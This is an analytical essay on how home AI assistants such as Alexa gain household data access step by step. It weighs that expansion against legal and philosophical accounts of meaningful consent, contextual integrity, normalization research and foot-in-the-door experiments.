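# Home AI Assistants, Gradual Expansion of Data Access, and Meaningful Consent

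## What home AI assistants can access and what consent requires

A home AI assistant is software in speakers, displays, cameras or phone apps that answers requests and carries out tasks in a household. The best-known examples are Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. Early products responded to short spoken commands to play a song, set a timer or report the weather. Newer assistants, such as Alexa+ (Amazon's version based on large language models) and Google's Gemini for Home, can between them read calendars and email, interpret camera footage, order goods and operate door locks. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of users worldwide at more than 422 million by 2024.

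Few households hand over all of this on the first day. Access grows through access steps. An access step is one change that lets an assistant collect, keep, combine, share or act on more household data than before. Some steps happen when a user taps "allow". Others come with a new default, the setting that applies when the user does nothing. People disagree about whether those who live with the devices have agreed to the resulting access in a way that leaves them in control of it.

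### The path of a spoken request

Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe how the speaker handles speech. The speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, usually "Alexa". By default, it doesn't store or send audio until it detects a match or someone presses a button. A light then turns blue and the device streams sound to Amazon's servers, starting from a fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers run a second, more powerful check and stop the stream if they don't find the word. Some false matches still pass this check. Amazon calls them false wakes, and the name "Alex" or a voice on television can cause one. The resulting audio is saved in the account's history, where the owner can find and delete it.

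When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people keep talking to the assistant without repeating the wake word. The software sometimes mistakes a remark to someone else in the room for another request.

Once the audio arrives, Amazon's software makes a text transcript, interprets it and places the order with the account's default payment and shipping details. Requests can also go to a "skill", an add-on from an outside developer, who may receive the transcript but not the recording. If the user doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the content of the request to several and start the one that seems best able to answer.

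How long Amazon keeps a recording depends on the customer's settings. According to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*, an Amazon vice president told US Senator Chris Coons that the company kept recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them. Customers can now choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months. They can also choose to save no recordings, but Amazon then still keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation, and Alexa can no longer recognize individual voices. Deletion does not remove records of what Alexa did, products the customer searched for, information from shared documents, or any model that Amazon has already trained on the data. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that when a customer reports a fault, the company also retains a copy of the related transcripts.

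Human reviewers check what Amazon calls an "extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions, for instance to see whether Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Amazon also uses interactions to train its models, personalize answers and choose advertisements, so a person who orders paper towels may later hear about cleaning products. That person notices the device's blue light and the parcel, but not how Amazon uses the interaction. Customers can switch off interest-based advertising.

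### Kinds of access, and what they reveal together

Speech is only one of the things an assistant can draw on. The table groups Alexa's access, as Amazon describes it, into seven kinds.

| Kind of access | What Alexa receives or can do | If the user changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Recordings and transcripts of requests; on some devices, sounds such as breaking glass | Starts at the wake word; other sounds need a choice by the user |
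| Voice identification | An acoustic model of a person's voice, kept in the cloud | Off until someone creates a voice ID |
| Video | Video calls, a remote view of the room, a numeric representation of a face | Remote view on for certain devices; face recognition off |
| Presence | Whether someone is near, from ultrasound and sometimes wifi signals | Capability on for supported devices |
| Accounts | Contacts, calendars, events and other content from email | Email off until someone links it |
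| Payments | Purchases with the account's stored payment details | On; the user can add a spoken code or turn it off |
| Locks and appliances | Control of devices, plus their status and usage history, including changes people make by hand | Once devices connect, automatic suggestions and some automatic actions are on |

Combining these sources reveals more than any one of them does. Suppose Ben owns an Alexa account and lives with his mother, Maria. He helps her create a voice ID so that Alexa plays her music. Some months later he connects the hall light and the front-door lock, and then his email, where her appointments arrive. The account now has records of a voice asking what day it is four times before noon, the hall light going on and off between two and four in the morning, and the front door staying shut when it used to open at ten. It also has a message from a memory clinic. The repeated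 question might be absent-mindedness, and anyone in the house could be using the light. Together, though, the records suggest that Maria's memory is failing and that she is at home all day. Ben had an ordinary reason for each connection. Maria is largely a bystander, a person whose data is collected by a device that someone else owns and configures.

Amazon is not necessarily drawing any such conclusion about anyone, but combining data is a normal part of how Alexa works. Hunches, the feature behind Alexa's automatic suggestions, uses the state of household devices, past interactions and signals such as location to guess what a user wants.

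In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes the general pattern as a chain in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. She retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest lets slip at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest then mentions having been that first person. Together the two remarks reveal that the guest had confessed to murder, though neither does so alone.

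It is less clear which rules should govern the conclusion. Nissenbaum rejects the common company reasoning that obtaining each piece of data legitimately permits any use of what follows from it. She suggests that the norms for a conclusion might also apply to the data behind it. For example, if vitamin purchases can reveal a pregnancy, the stricter norms about pregnancy may have to cover those purchases too. The proposal fits the case of Maria's hall light, but it is hard to apply in general, because nearly any household signal could become medically relevant when combined with enough others. Nissenbaum also concedes that raw signals, such as a motion detector's output, seem to have no meaning of their own, so norms that attach to meaningful kinds of information don't cover them.

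### The conditions of consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the official text on EUR-Lex, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. A setting that is on by default involves no such action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to show that the person consented. If the request appears in a longer document, it must be distinguishable from the other matters and written in clear and plain language. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. An important factor in judging whether consent was free is whether the company made its service conditional on data that the service does not need. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, so accessing data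 without it is not automatically unlawful.

Philosophers developed their account of informed consent mainly for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Writers often break this into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consent. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, object that such a list describes what institutions check and misses what consent is. For example, a physician who undergoes a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent even if nobody discloses anything.

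Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of consent. In the first, autonomous authorization, a person intentionally gives someone else permission to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second, "effective" consent, is whatever satisfies the rules in force. Their example is a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, agrees to donate a kidney to her twin in a state where the legal age for consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent is not effective. The reverse can happen in a household when someone taps "agree" and satisfies every rule but could not describe what they had permitted.

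Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent requires. Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person who does not substantially understand has not authorized anything. Other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that a fair opportunity to understand is sufficient, even if the person neglects it. A clear and accessible settings page would do much more to legitimize an assistant's access on the second view than on the first. For home assistants, meaningful consent draws on both the law and the philosophy and is agreement that is informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Maria's position shows how demanding this standard is, because she may know that the speaker is there and still have no practical way to refuse it short of moving out.

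### One step and the accumulated whole

Consent to an access step covers a single change, such as linking an email account. To oversee the assistant's access as a whole, the people in the home need to be able to find out everything it now holds and can do, judge whether they want that, and reverse it if they do not.

A household can agree to each kind of access without agreeing to what the data reveals in combination. Someone who agrees separately to all seven kinds of access in the table makes seven decisions, but nobody asks about the 21 possible pairs, or the 120 possible combinations if larger groups count as well. What each new kind of data reveals also depends on what the assistant could already access. Amazon would have learned much less about Maria from Ben's email if the account had held no record of her voice or her nights.

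The legal requirement for specific consent does not close this gap and may widen it. The IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, says companies must provide separate information and a separate opt-in for each purpose. This stops a company from hiding an unwelcome use among welcome ones, but it also means users are asked about each use separately and not about all the uses together.

A broad authorization could get around this. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a person may authorize another to act within general guidelines, and that a patient could even autonomously leave all treatment decisions to a physician. An owner might tell Amazon to add whatever features it thinks useful, and this would count as consent if the owner understood what it meant. The problem is that a series of narrow permissions can add up to a broad one that nobody knowingly gave. This is also harder to undo than a single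 step. Withdrawing consent under the GDPR does not make earlier processing unlawful, and Amazon may keep using models that it trained on data the customer has since deleted.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can be used to describe what each step changes. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. A full description of a flow has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) stresses that all five are necessary and that the people involved must be identified by their roles, such as doctor or employer. A change in any one parameter can break a norm. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018),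 in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, give the example of medical records that a patient willingly shows to a doctor in confidence but would hesitate to show to a boss. Consent is one transmission principle among many, so a flow can have the subject's consent and still go to the wrong recipient. People also cannot hold a company to their norms over a flow they have not noticed, a danger that *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of older adults and voice devices, raises about technology in the home.

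Researchers can also use the five parameters to measure norms. Apthorpe and colleagues asked 1,731 American adults to rate 3,840 possible data flows from household devices, including a personal assistant like the Amazon Echo. The average respondent found flows to recipients outside the home generally unacceptable unless the owner had consented. However, the survey covered only the owner's data, not that of spouses, children or guests, so it does not show what people would think of Maria's case. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 412 users in China and interviewed 40 of them, found that perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network and again when the provider passed data to third parties. Promises of anonymity did little to reduce the worry about third parties, largely because users did not trust those promises. Both studies record what people say about data flows, which may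 differ from what they later allow.

Norms can change, which complicates applying the theory here. If people object less to a bedroom camera after five years of living near one, the camera may now fit the norms of the home, or its presence may have weakened those norms. Nissenbaum argues that familiarity alone does not show that a practice is acceptable. She starts by favouring established norms, then compares the old and new practices by the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

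### Erosion or learning

Some argue that step-by-step expansion erodes consent and defeats informed oversight by the people who live with the devices. In their view, each new request looks small beside what the household already allows, and repeated exposure makes the practice seem ordinary, which is called normalization. The household ends up with an arrangement it would have refused if a company had proposed all of it on the first day.

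The rival view is that people extend access because they have found it worthwhile. Families may hire a babysitter for one evening, later give them a key, and perhaps eventually lend them the car, and few would call that a failure of consent. The philosophy of consent gives this view some support, since some experiences are impossible to comprehend in advance, and Faden and Beauchamp's physician example shows that knowledge can come from sources other than a disclosure form. Amazon (2026) reports that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as they did with its predecessor. We would expect such a rise if people found the wider access useful, but it doesn't measure how well they understand that access.

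After living with a home assistant for a few months, people can tell whether it orders the right towels and turns off the right lights. They learn very little about who reviewed a recording or what someone could infer from the door lock's data. Because harm of this kind would be hard to see, not having noticed any is weak evidence that none occurred.

Both processes may be at work in the same home, for different kinds of data, but they should produce different behavior. If people are learning, those who find out more about how an assistant handles data should either keep giving it more access or have reasons for stopping, and an unpleasant surprise should make them cut back. If erosion is at work, people should accept requests more often as the requests are repeated, and go along with the default, whether or not they know what they are accepting.

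## Theories of how small steps could undermine consent

The claim that gradual expansion erodes consent rests on several premises, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. For a household, the argument runs like this:

1. People decide on each access step separately and compare it with what the assistant can already do.
2. Judged that way, most steps look worth taking, because the benefit comes at once and the cost seems small.
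3. The harm depends on everything the assistant can access, so it can exceed the costs that people noticed at each step.
4. Taking one step makes people readier to take the next, or makes the next one cheaper.
5. People rarely reverse a step.
6. A household can therefore reach an arrangement that it would have refused at the start.
7. Agreeing to each step does not amount to agreeing to that arrangement.

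Most of these statements are claims about how people behave, but statement 7 is a moral claim. Someone who likes the arrangement today may reject statement 7 because they think present approval matters more than a refusal that nobody ever made. Some versions of the argument don't need every statement on the list. If combined data does enough harm, a household can end up worse off even if nobody's attitudes change.

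### Nicks, chops and the law

*Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) applies the argument to American law. It defines a privacy nick as a deployment of technology that lets others know or use more information about people but carries little risk of immediate harm. A privacy chop does this to a degree that creates a serious, immediate and unreasonable risk. The names allude to death by a thousand cuts.

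To tell nicks from chops, the authors ask how much easier a deployment makes it to watch people, how sharply it breaks with existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects. Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, which gathered more than three billion images of faces from the internet and let police search them. The public learned of the database from a newspaper in January 2020. The authors treat Amazon's Ring doorbell camera as a nick because people already knew about security cameras and the doorbells spread slowly. They still say that it makes filming a street easy, gives police more power and has reached a great many homes.

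The distinction therefore depends heavily on pace, which is easier to judge in hindsight. It also depends on who is affected. For Ben, the account owner in the earlier example, linking his email to Alexa may be a nick, but it may be something worse for his mother, Maria, whose clinic appointments arrive in that inbox.

The authors' central claim is that law and habit reinforce each other. American courts often ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", a test from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case about police eavesdropping on a telephone booth. What people can reasonably expect depends partly on what is already common. The law permits a product that makes only a nick in privacy, because the intrusion is too small to count as a violation. As the product spreads, people get used to it and expect less privacy. Courts then judge the next product against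 these lower expectations, and may allow what they would once have rejected.

In 1974, the legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam argued that if the law protected only what people actually expected, a government could remove the protection by announcing on television every half hour that it was watching everyone. Justice Stevens made a related point in his dissent in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). The majority held that police had conducted a search by pointing a thermal imager at a house, partly because the device was not in general public use. Stevens objected that the threat to privacy would grow as such equipment became more common, just when the majority's protection would lapse.

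Courts also tend to look at each small intrusion in isolation. They usually want proof of a concrete injury, treat people who agreed to a practice as having waived their objections, and examine one party's act toward one person. This misses harm that builds up over many acts or falls on someone else in the house. Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman add in *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* that judges who wait for norms to settle before intervening leave technology companies to shape those norms.

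The loop fits police searches better than it fits home assistants. The Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches, binds the government, not Amazon. The European definition of consent does not loosen as people grow used to a device, so in Europe the loop would depend mainly on habit making users quicker to agree. Courts do not always follow habit either. The police lost in *Kyllo*, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that judges strengthen protection when a new tool gives the police much more power. Hartzog and colleagues think such corrections cannot restore the old balance as long as the law bases its standard on people's expectations.

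### From common to acceptable

The loop works only if exposure changes what people think. Selinger and Rhee (2021), in *Normalizing Surveillance*, make the strong claim that widespread surveillance will typically make people favorably disposed toward it, and they argue that findings in moral psychology support this. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, draws three processes from their essay: selective attention, in which people focus on a technology's benefits and overlook its costs; habituation, in which repeated exposure leaves them unmoved; and rationalization, in which they find reasons to approve of what they are already doing. Habituation alone would not be enough to support the strong claim, since people can stop noticing a ticking clock without coming to like it.

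Hartzog and colleagues point to experiments on how people decide what is normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2016) asked 92 Americans about 20 topics, such as how much television people watch. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. The first group put average television viewing at four hours a day, while the third put the normal amount at about three. For 70% of the topics, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance.

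Across the 20 topics, the amount people considered normal was about 7% higher when the average was 10% higher and the ideal was the same. It was about 3% higher when the ideal was 10% higher. If the same holds for surveillance, people who see more cameras will come to consider more cameras normal, though those who think the ideal number is zero will resist somewhat. However, Bear and Knobe compared different topics at one time and did not follow anyone while a practice spread.

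People can also consider something normal without accepting it. Hartzog and colleagues suggest that when a practice feels normal, people can become less motivated to act against it, even if their moral beliefs stay the same. Someone who thinks using Facebook is wrong but normal may feel less bad about it than someone who thinks it is wrong and strange, and so may be less likely to quit. This is plausible, but the authors concede that they do not know whether familiarity makes people favor surveillance, or how widespread the effect would be. They say the best studies would follow people over time.

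Sundquist cites interviews in which the researchers Seberger and Patil described a fictional COVID-19 app, linked to a smart thermometer, that would keep sharing data after the outbreak ended. Participants expected its makers to pass their data to unknown third parties for profit, yet they accepted this for "the greater good". Sundquist takes this as evidence that people are becoming habituated. But the participants may have thought that slowing an epidemic was worth the loss of privacy, and one interview cannot show that their standards had fallen.

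### A shifting point of comparison

Attitudes can also change because people lose track of where they started. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baselines syndrome". Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* gives the example of a young fisherman who thinks a catch of a few scrawny sardines is natural, while an older one remembers a sea full of large animals. In *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, Schneier and Raghavan apply the idea to the internet and recommend asking what a healthy system would look like instead of comparing today's privacy with last year's. A child who grows up with a smart speaker in the kitchen has no earlier arrangement to compare it with. Adults do, but nothing prompts them to compare when a new feature arrives.

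A small step can also make a larger one seem moderate by changing the options people compare. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives an example from gun control in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. When the choices are no ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns and a ban on all handguns, the last looks extreme. Once the narrow ban is in force, a ban on all firearms may become an option, making the handgun ban the middle choice. Similarly, a family with no cameras may find one in the living room extreme, but it may seem moderate once they have a camera at the door and have seen an advertisement for one in every room.

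In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, from the same series, Volokh also suggests that people take a law's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are probably sound. Users may similarly assume that a feature would not be on by default if it were dangerous. This can be reasonable, since journalists and regulators do examine popular products, but it means users give a company's own choice of setting some of the trust they would give an independent judgment.

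### Costs that appear only in combination

A household can misjudge harms like the exposure of Maria's memory problems even if its point of comparison and attitudes never change. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2019) make a similar complaint about consent to facial recognition, calling the risks to individuals "impossibly opaque".

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a household considers eight access steps. Each has a benefit of 1.5 and a visible drawback of 1, so each looks worth taking. But every pair of steps also adds a hidden drawback of 0.25, because of what the two reveal together.

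| Steps taken | Total benefit | Total cost | Cost added by the latest step | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 9.75 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 12.25 | 2.5 | −1.75 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 | 2.75 | −3 |

Eight accesses form 28 pairs, so the hidden harm comes to 7 and the total harm to 15, against a benefit of 12. The household should have stopped after two or three steps, since every step from the fourth on does more harm than good. After four steps, though, the household is still better off than it was without the assistant. If it only asks whether the assistant has been worth having, the answer will still be yes for some time after it should have stopped.

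For the same reason, the household doesn't turn back. Once all eight accesses are in place, giving up any one would save 2.75 and lose 1.5. But the household can't see the hidden part of the saving, so it thinks it would lose 1.5 to save 1.

The result depends on the size of the hidden harm. If each pair added less than about 0.14 of harm, all eight steps together would still be worth taking. Combinations can also bring benefits that no single access provides. An assistant with access to both the calendar and traffic data can tell Ben when to leave for the clinic. An extra benefit of 0.25 per pair would cancel the hidden harm, and the household would be right to accept all eight steps. The illustration shows that sensible individual decisions can add up to a bad result, but not that they do so in real homes.

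### Inertia and lock-in

Inertia means that people leave access in place because nothing prompts them to reconsider it. Ben might turn on a remote view of the living room while he is on holiday and never turn it off, even though doing so would take a minute and he might well want to if asked. Sundquist notes that most of the American laws that expanded surveillance after the September 11, 2001, attacks are still in force, although lawmakers may have kept them because they value them. Inertia can also limit access, because someone who never opens the settings never turns anything on. It favors expansion when the company expands access itself or chooses a default that allows it.

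Lock-in means that going back has become difficult or expensive. Ben may have bought locks and lights that work best with Alexa, and Maria may now rely on its reminders. Hartzog and colleagues, drawing on Volokh, describe how earlier investment can also make the next step cheap. For example, a town installs security cameras under a strict policy that rules out facial recognition. Years later, adding it costs almost nothing, so opponents have to argue against what looks like a bargain. A home that already has microphones and cameras is in a similar position when a software update can give them a new use. A yearly reminder to review the settings might overcome inertia, but it would do little for someone who would have to replace the front-door lock to switch.

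A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how much making acceptance permanent matters. A company asks people for access to their email, and they refuse 90% of the time. The company asks again after each refusal, but an acceptance is permanent. If each answer is independent of the earlier ones, the chance of refusing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. About 65% of people have therefore accepted after ten requests, and more than half by the seventh. If each new answer replaced the last one, only about 10% would be sharing their email at any moment.

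The chance of accepting in this illustration is 10% every time, so a rising total of acceptances doesn't prove that people have become more willing to share, which is what normalization would mean. The 65% figure depends on the answers being independent. If one person in ten always says yes and the others never do, the total stays at 10% however often the company asks. Real users probably fall somewhere in between, with some firm refusals and some that depend on whether the person was in a hurry.

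### Whether the slope is a fallacy

Critics often dismiss slippery-slope arguments for predicting a disaster without naming a cause strong enough to bring it about before people change course. Naming the causes is a better defense than the parable of the frog that does not notice the water heating up, which Volokh retells in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* while saying he has not checked it. In *Slippery Slope June*, he argues that one decision can make another more likely in many ways, many of which have little to do with changes in moral attitudes. The hidden costs and permanent acceptances in the two illustrations are examples.

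Such causes support only a claim about likelihood. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes in legal reasoning, says that accepting one argument makes a later one more likely, but not necessarily highly likely or inevitable. Hartzog and colleagues agree when they defend slippery slope reasoning, but they also write that an irreversible loss of privacy is inevitable without legal change. The mechanisms they describe do not establish that. Several American cities have banned some uses of facial recognition, and in 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's system for recognizing people in photos.

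Hartzog and colleagues take the public's changing response to smart glasses as a sign that norms have shifted. Google Glass, which had a camera, met a public backlash after its introduction in 2013, while later smart glasses, including a pair made by Meta and Ray-Ban, met with more excitement than horror. Norms may have shifted, but the later glasses were also different products, and people may have liked them better for that reason.

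Hartzog makes the related claim in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even benign uses of facial recognition can start a dangerous process of normalization. *Privacy Nicks* gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which encrypts a person's faceprint and keeps it on the phone. Almost no information leaves the owner's control, so the feared harm must come from people getting used to having their faces scanned. Supporting this claim would require evidence that unlocking a phone this way makes people more tolerant of facial recognition elsewhere, such as in a shop. The argument about a household requires much less evidence, because the family in the first illustration is worse off by the sixth step even if attitudes in wider society haven't changed.

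### Changed minds

That someone would have refused an arrangement at the start does not show that anything went wrong on the way to accepting it. Many people who happily share a bank account after ten years of marriage would have refused to do so on a first date. Suppose Ben would have refused the whole arrangement three years ago but is happy with it now. Supporters of the erosion view treat the earlier refusal as his true preference, but it isn't obvious why they should, since it may have come from unfamiliarity or a misunderstanding.

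Hartzog and colleagues reply that it matters how the change came about. They point to the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more simply because they have met it before. They consider it a loss of autonomy if Ben approves of the camera for that reason alone, because the influence works without his awareness and gives him no good reason for his new opinion.

This argument is too broad if it applies to every taste that grows with exposure. People learn to like coffee and unfamiliar music in much the same way, and nobody thinks they need protection from that. But a liking for coffee mainly concerns the drinker's own pleasure, whereas a decision about a camera involves risks that can be estimated well or badly, some of them to other people. Familiarity is a poor guide to those risks. A fairer standard would be whether Ben still approved after learning what the assistant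 could access and how his opinion had changed. Even then, his approval could not replace Maria's.

### Trying a product as a way to become informed

People often cannot judge an assistant until they have lived with it, so if they refused all access until they fully understood it, they would miss out on a good deal of useful technology. Gradual access may even be better for consent than a single decision on the first day, because the household can use what it learned from each step to decide on the next.

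People learn well from trying something when the results are visible, come soon and can be traced to the choice that caused them. In the first illustration, the household would learn the benefit of 1.5 and the visible loss of 1, but not the 0.25 for each pair. Another year of use would therefore make it more confident but no better informed about the total.

People also have to be able to end a trial. Sundquist summarizes a 2020 review by the management scholars Fast and Jago, which lists four reasons people rationalize surveillance by algorithms. People notice the convenience, underestimate the harm of sharing information, learn about the costs only after they have started using the technology, if at all, and come to believe that it is here to stay. By the time they learn about the costs, leaving has already become harder. Some people then persuade themselves that they are content, so satisfaction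 is stronger evidence of learning among those who could easily stop.

### Observations that would tell erosion from learning

When people become less cautious about sharing data, it is useful to know whether they also become less concerned. If they share more and worry less, they may have learned that the risk is small, or they may have become used to it. Researchers would have to check whether people's beliefs about the device had become more accurate to tell which. If people share more and worry as much as before, they have not been reassured. They may value the benefits more, or they may have reached digital resignation, which means giving up on protecting their data because control seems impossible, without approving of the collection. Sundquist cites research on the pandemic in which awareness of privacy intrusions rose without widespread resistance. That result fits resignation but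 fits poorly with the idea that people simply stop noticing.

A more direct test would show people everything their assistant can access, with examples of what the data reveals in combination, and let them withdraw any part of it. Withdrawing would have to be easy, or lock-in would be mistaken for approval. People who had learned that the access was worthwhile should mostly keep it. If many withdrew access they had earlier agreed to, their separate decisions had not added up to an informed choice about the whole. Vivid examples might frighten people into giving up access they were right to want, so researchers should check some months later whether they had turned it back on.

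Someone who has learned from experience might reasonably reverse a refusal when the feature improves or a new need arises, such as a parent's illness. Researchers should therefore repeat a request while nothing else changes, and measure what share of the people still refusing accept each time. In the second illustration that share stays at 10%, while under normalization it should rise. A rise could also come from the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare people who had agreed to something smaller with people who had only heard the same request before.

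## Experiments on repeated and escalating requests for data

*Compliance Without Pressure*, a 1966 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, introduced the foot-in-the-door effect. Posing as a consumer group, Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them eight questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked each woman whether five or six men could spend two hours in her home, going through her cupboards and listing the products. They compared the responses of women who had answered the soap questions with those of women who had only heard from the same caller.

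Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% said yes. The share was 33% among women who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 28% among those who had only heard the caller describe the group, and 22% among those who had received no earlier call. Each group had 36 women, so the gap between 22% and 28% was two people. Carrying out the small request seems to have mattered much more than hearing from the caller.

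In another experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. About 17% agreed when this was the only request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when the small request had been about keeping California beautiful. If the same holds for data, agreeing to share a calendar could make a household more willing to accept a camera, even though the two requests have little in common.

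Later researchers found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of everyone asked said yes, about 59% would agree after a small request and 42% without one. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has since matched the original effect. In its own replications, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

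Dillard and colleagues also concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as charity or road safety. A company's request for data is not obviously prosocial. When Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried the technique on a commercial request for information, it did not significantly increase compliance compared with a control group. But Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, cite an experiment in which it worked online for a good cause. In that experiment, 4.9% of website visitors donated money when first asked to sign a petition, compared with 1.6% of other visitors.

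### Explanations of the effect

Psychologists disagree about why agreeing to a small request would make people more likely to agree to a larger one. According to self-perception theory, people who help with something minor conclude that they are helpful, and so they agree to help again. Another explanation is that people want their second answer to be consistent with their first, whatever they think of themselves. People may also become desensitized, so that their main decision is whether to share a kind of information at all, and sharing more of it seems like a matter of degree.

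These explanations have different implications for consent. If Ben, the account owner in the earlier example, links his email because he has come to see himself as relaxed about data, his attitude has changed. If he does it to be consistent, he may be as worried as ever. Self-perception theory predicts a stronger effect when the first request takes more effort, because a person who has done more has better evidence of being helpful. Dillard and colleagues did not find this pattern. They did find that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. This is a reason for caution about home assistants, since most access steps offer a useful feature as an incentive.

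The delay between requests also matters, at least when the same person makes both. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) followed a small request with a larger one, either immediately or two days later, made by either the same person or someone new. When the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than a control group, perhaps because they felt they had already done enough. In the other three conditions, they were more likely to agree.

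### Asking for the same data twice

Fleming and colleagues tested whether repeated requests could change what people disclose without changing how concerned they are. In their first study, 27 students answered up to 67 questions online, on subjects ranging from their height to their politics and sexual fantasies. One to three days later, in a laboratory, the researchers offered to buy the answers and publish them on a website for two weeks. The questions appeared one at a time, from least to most intrusive, and the sale ended at the first refusal. Each answer sold raised the student's chance of winning £5. The researchers never published anything, but all the students said they had believed the answers would become public.

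Later in the session, the researchers offered to publish the students' answers for another two weeks, with a new £5 prize. The average number of answers sold rose from 38.7 to 43.0. Because of the order of the questions, any extra answers a student sold were more intrusive than those already sold. With only 27 people, the estimate is rough, and the results are compatible with a true average rise of about one to eight answers.

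The second study was an online survey of 132 students, with a median completion time of 12 minutes. On a list of 70 items, participants marked the first one they would not sell for modest compensation. They did not hand over any data. They also completed a 15-item scale of privacy concern, then repeated both tasks later in the survey. The average number of items they were willing to sell rose from 25.3 to 27.8. Average concern went from 85.4 to 86.2 out of a possible 105, a change small enough to be due to chance.

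Participants therefore became willing to share more while worrying as much as before. Fleming and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the privacy paradox, the reported gap between people's concern about privacy and what they do to protect it. However, participants gave their second rating of concern just before their second decision about selling, so a fall in concern can't have caused the rise in disclosure. The study can't rule out a fall afterward, when people would start to rationalize what they had done.

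The averages also don't show how few people changed their answers. In the second study, 104 of the 132 participants gave the same answer both times. Another 18 offered an average of 24 more items the second time, and 10 offered an average of 10 fewer. If people who changed were equally likely to offer more or less, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The result therefore depends on a small number of very large increases.

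Some of those jumps may have been careless answers. Someone marking items at random would average about 35, near the middle of the list and well above 25.3, so inattention could have raised the average in the second study. It is a poor explanation for the first, where the average was above the middle of the scale and random answers would have lowered it.

Both studies also differ from the classic experiments in that the second request was the same size as the first. They therefore resemble an app that asks again after a refusal more than a company that asks for access to a calendar and later to a camera. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that repetition alone might explain the increase.

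Neither study included a group that received its first and only request when the others received their second. Without such a group, it's hard to tell whether the earlier request caused the rise. The students in the laboratory may have relaxed as the session went on. They may also have reasoned that once an answer had been public for two weeks, another two weeks would do little more harm. That would explain why they sold the same answers again, but not why they sold new ones.

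The studies raise a problem for the view that people extend access because experience has taught them it is worthwhile. Between the two requests, the students received no useful service and had no chance to see what came of sharing their data, so if the first request caused the increase, it did so without showing them whether sharing was worthwhile. In the laboratory, the researchers told half the students that a stranger's decisions would replace the ones they had just made, but this did not significantly change how much they sold.

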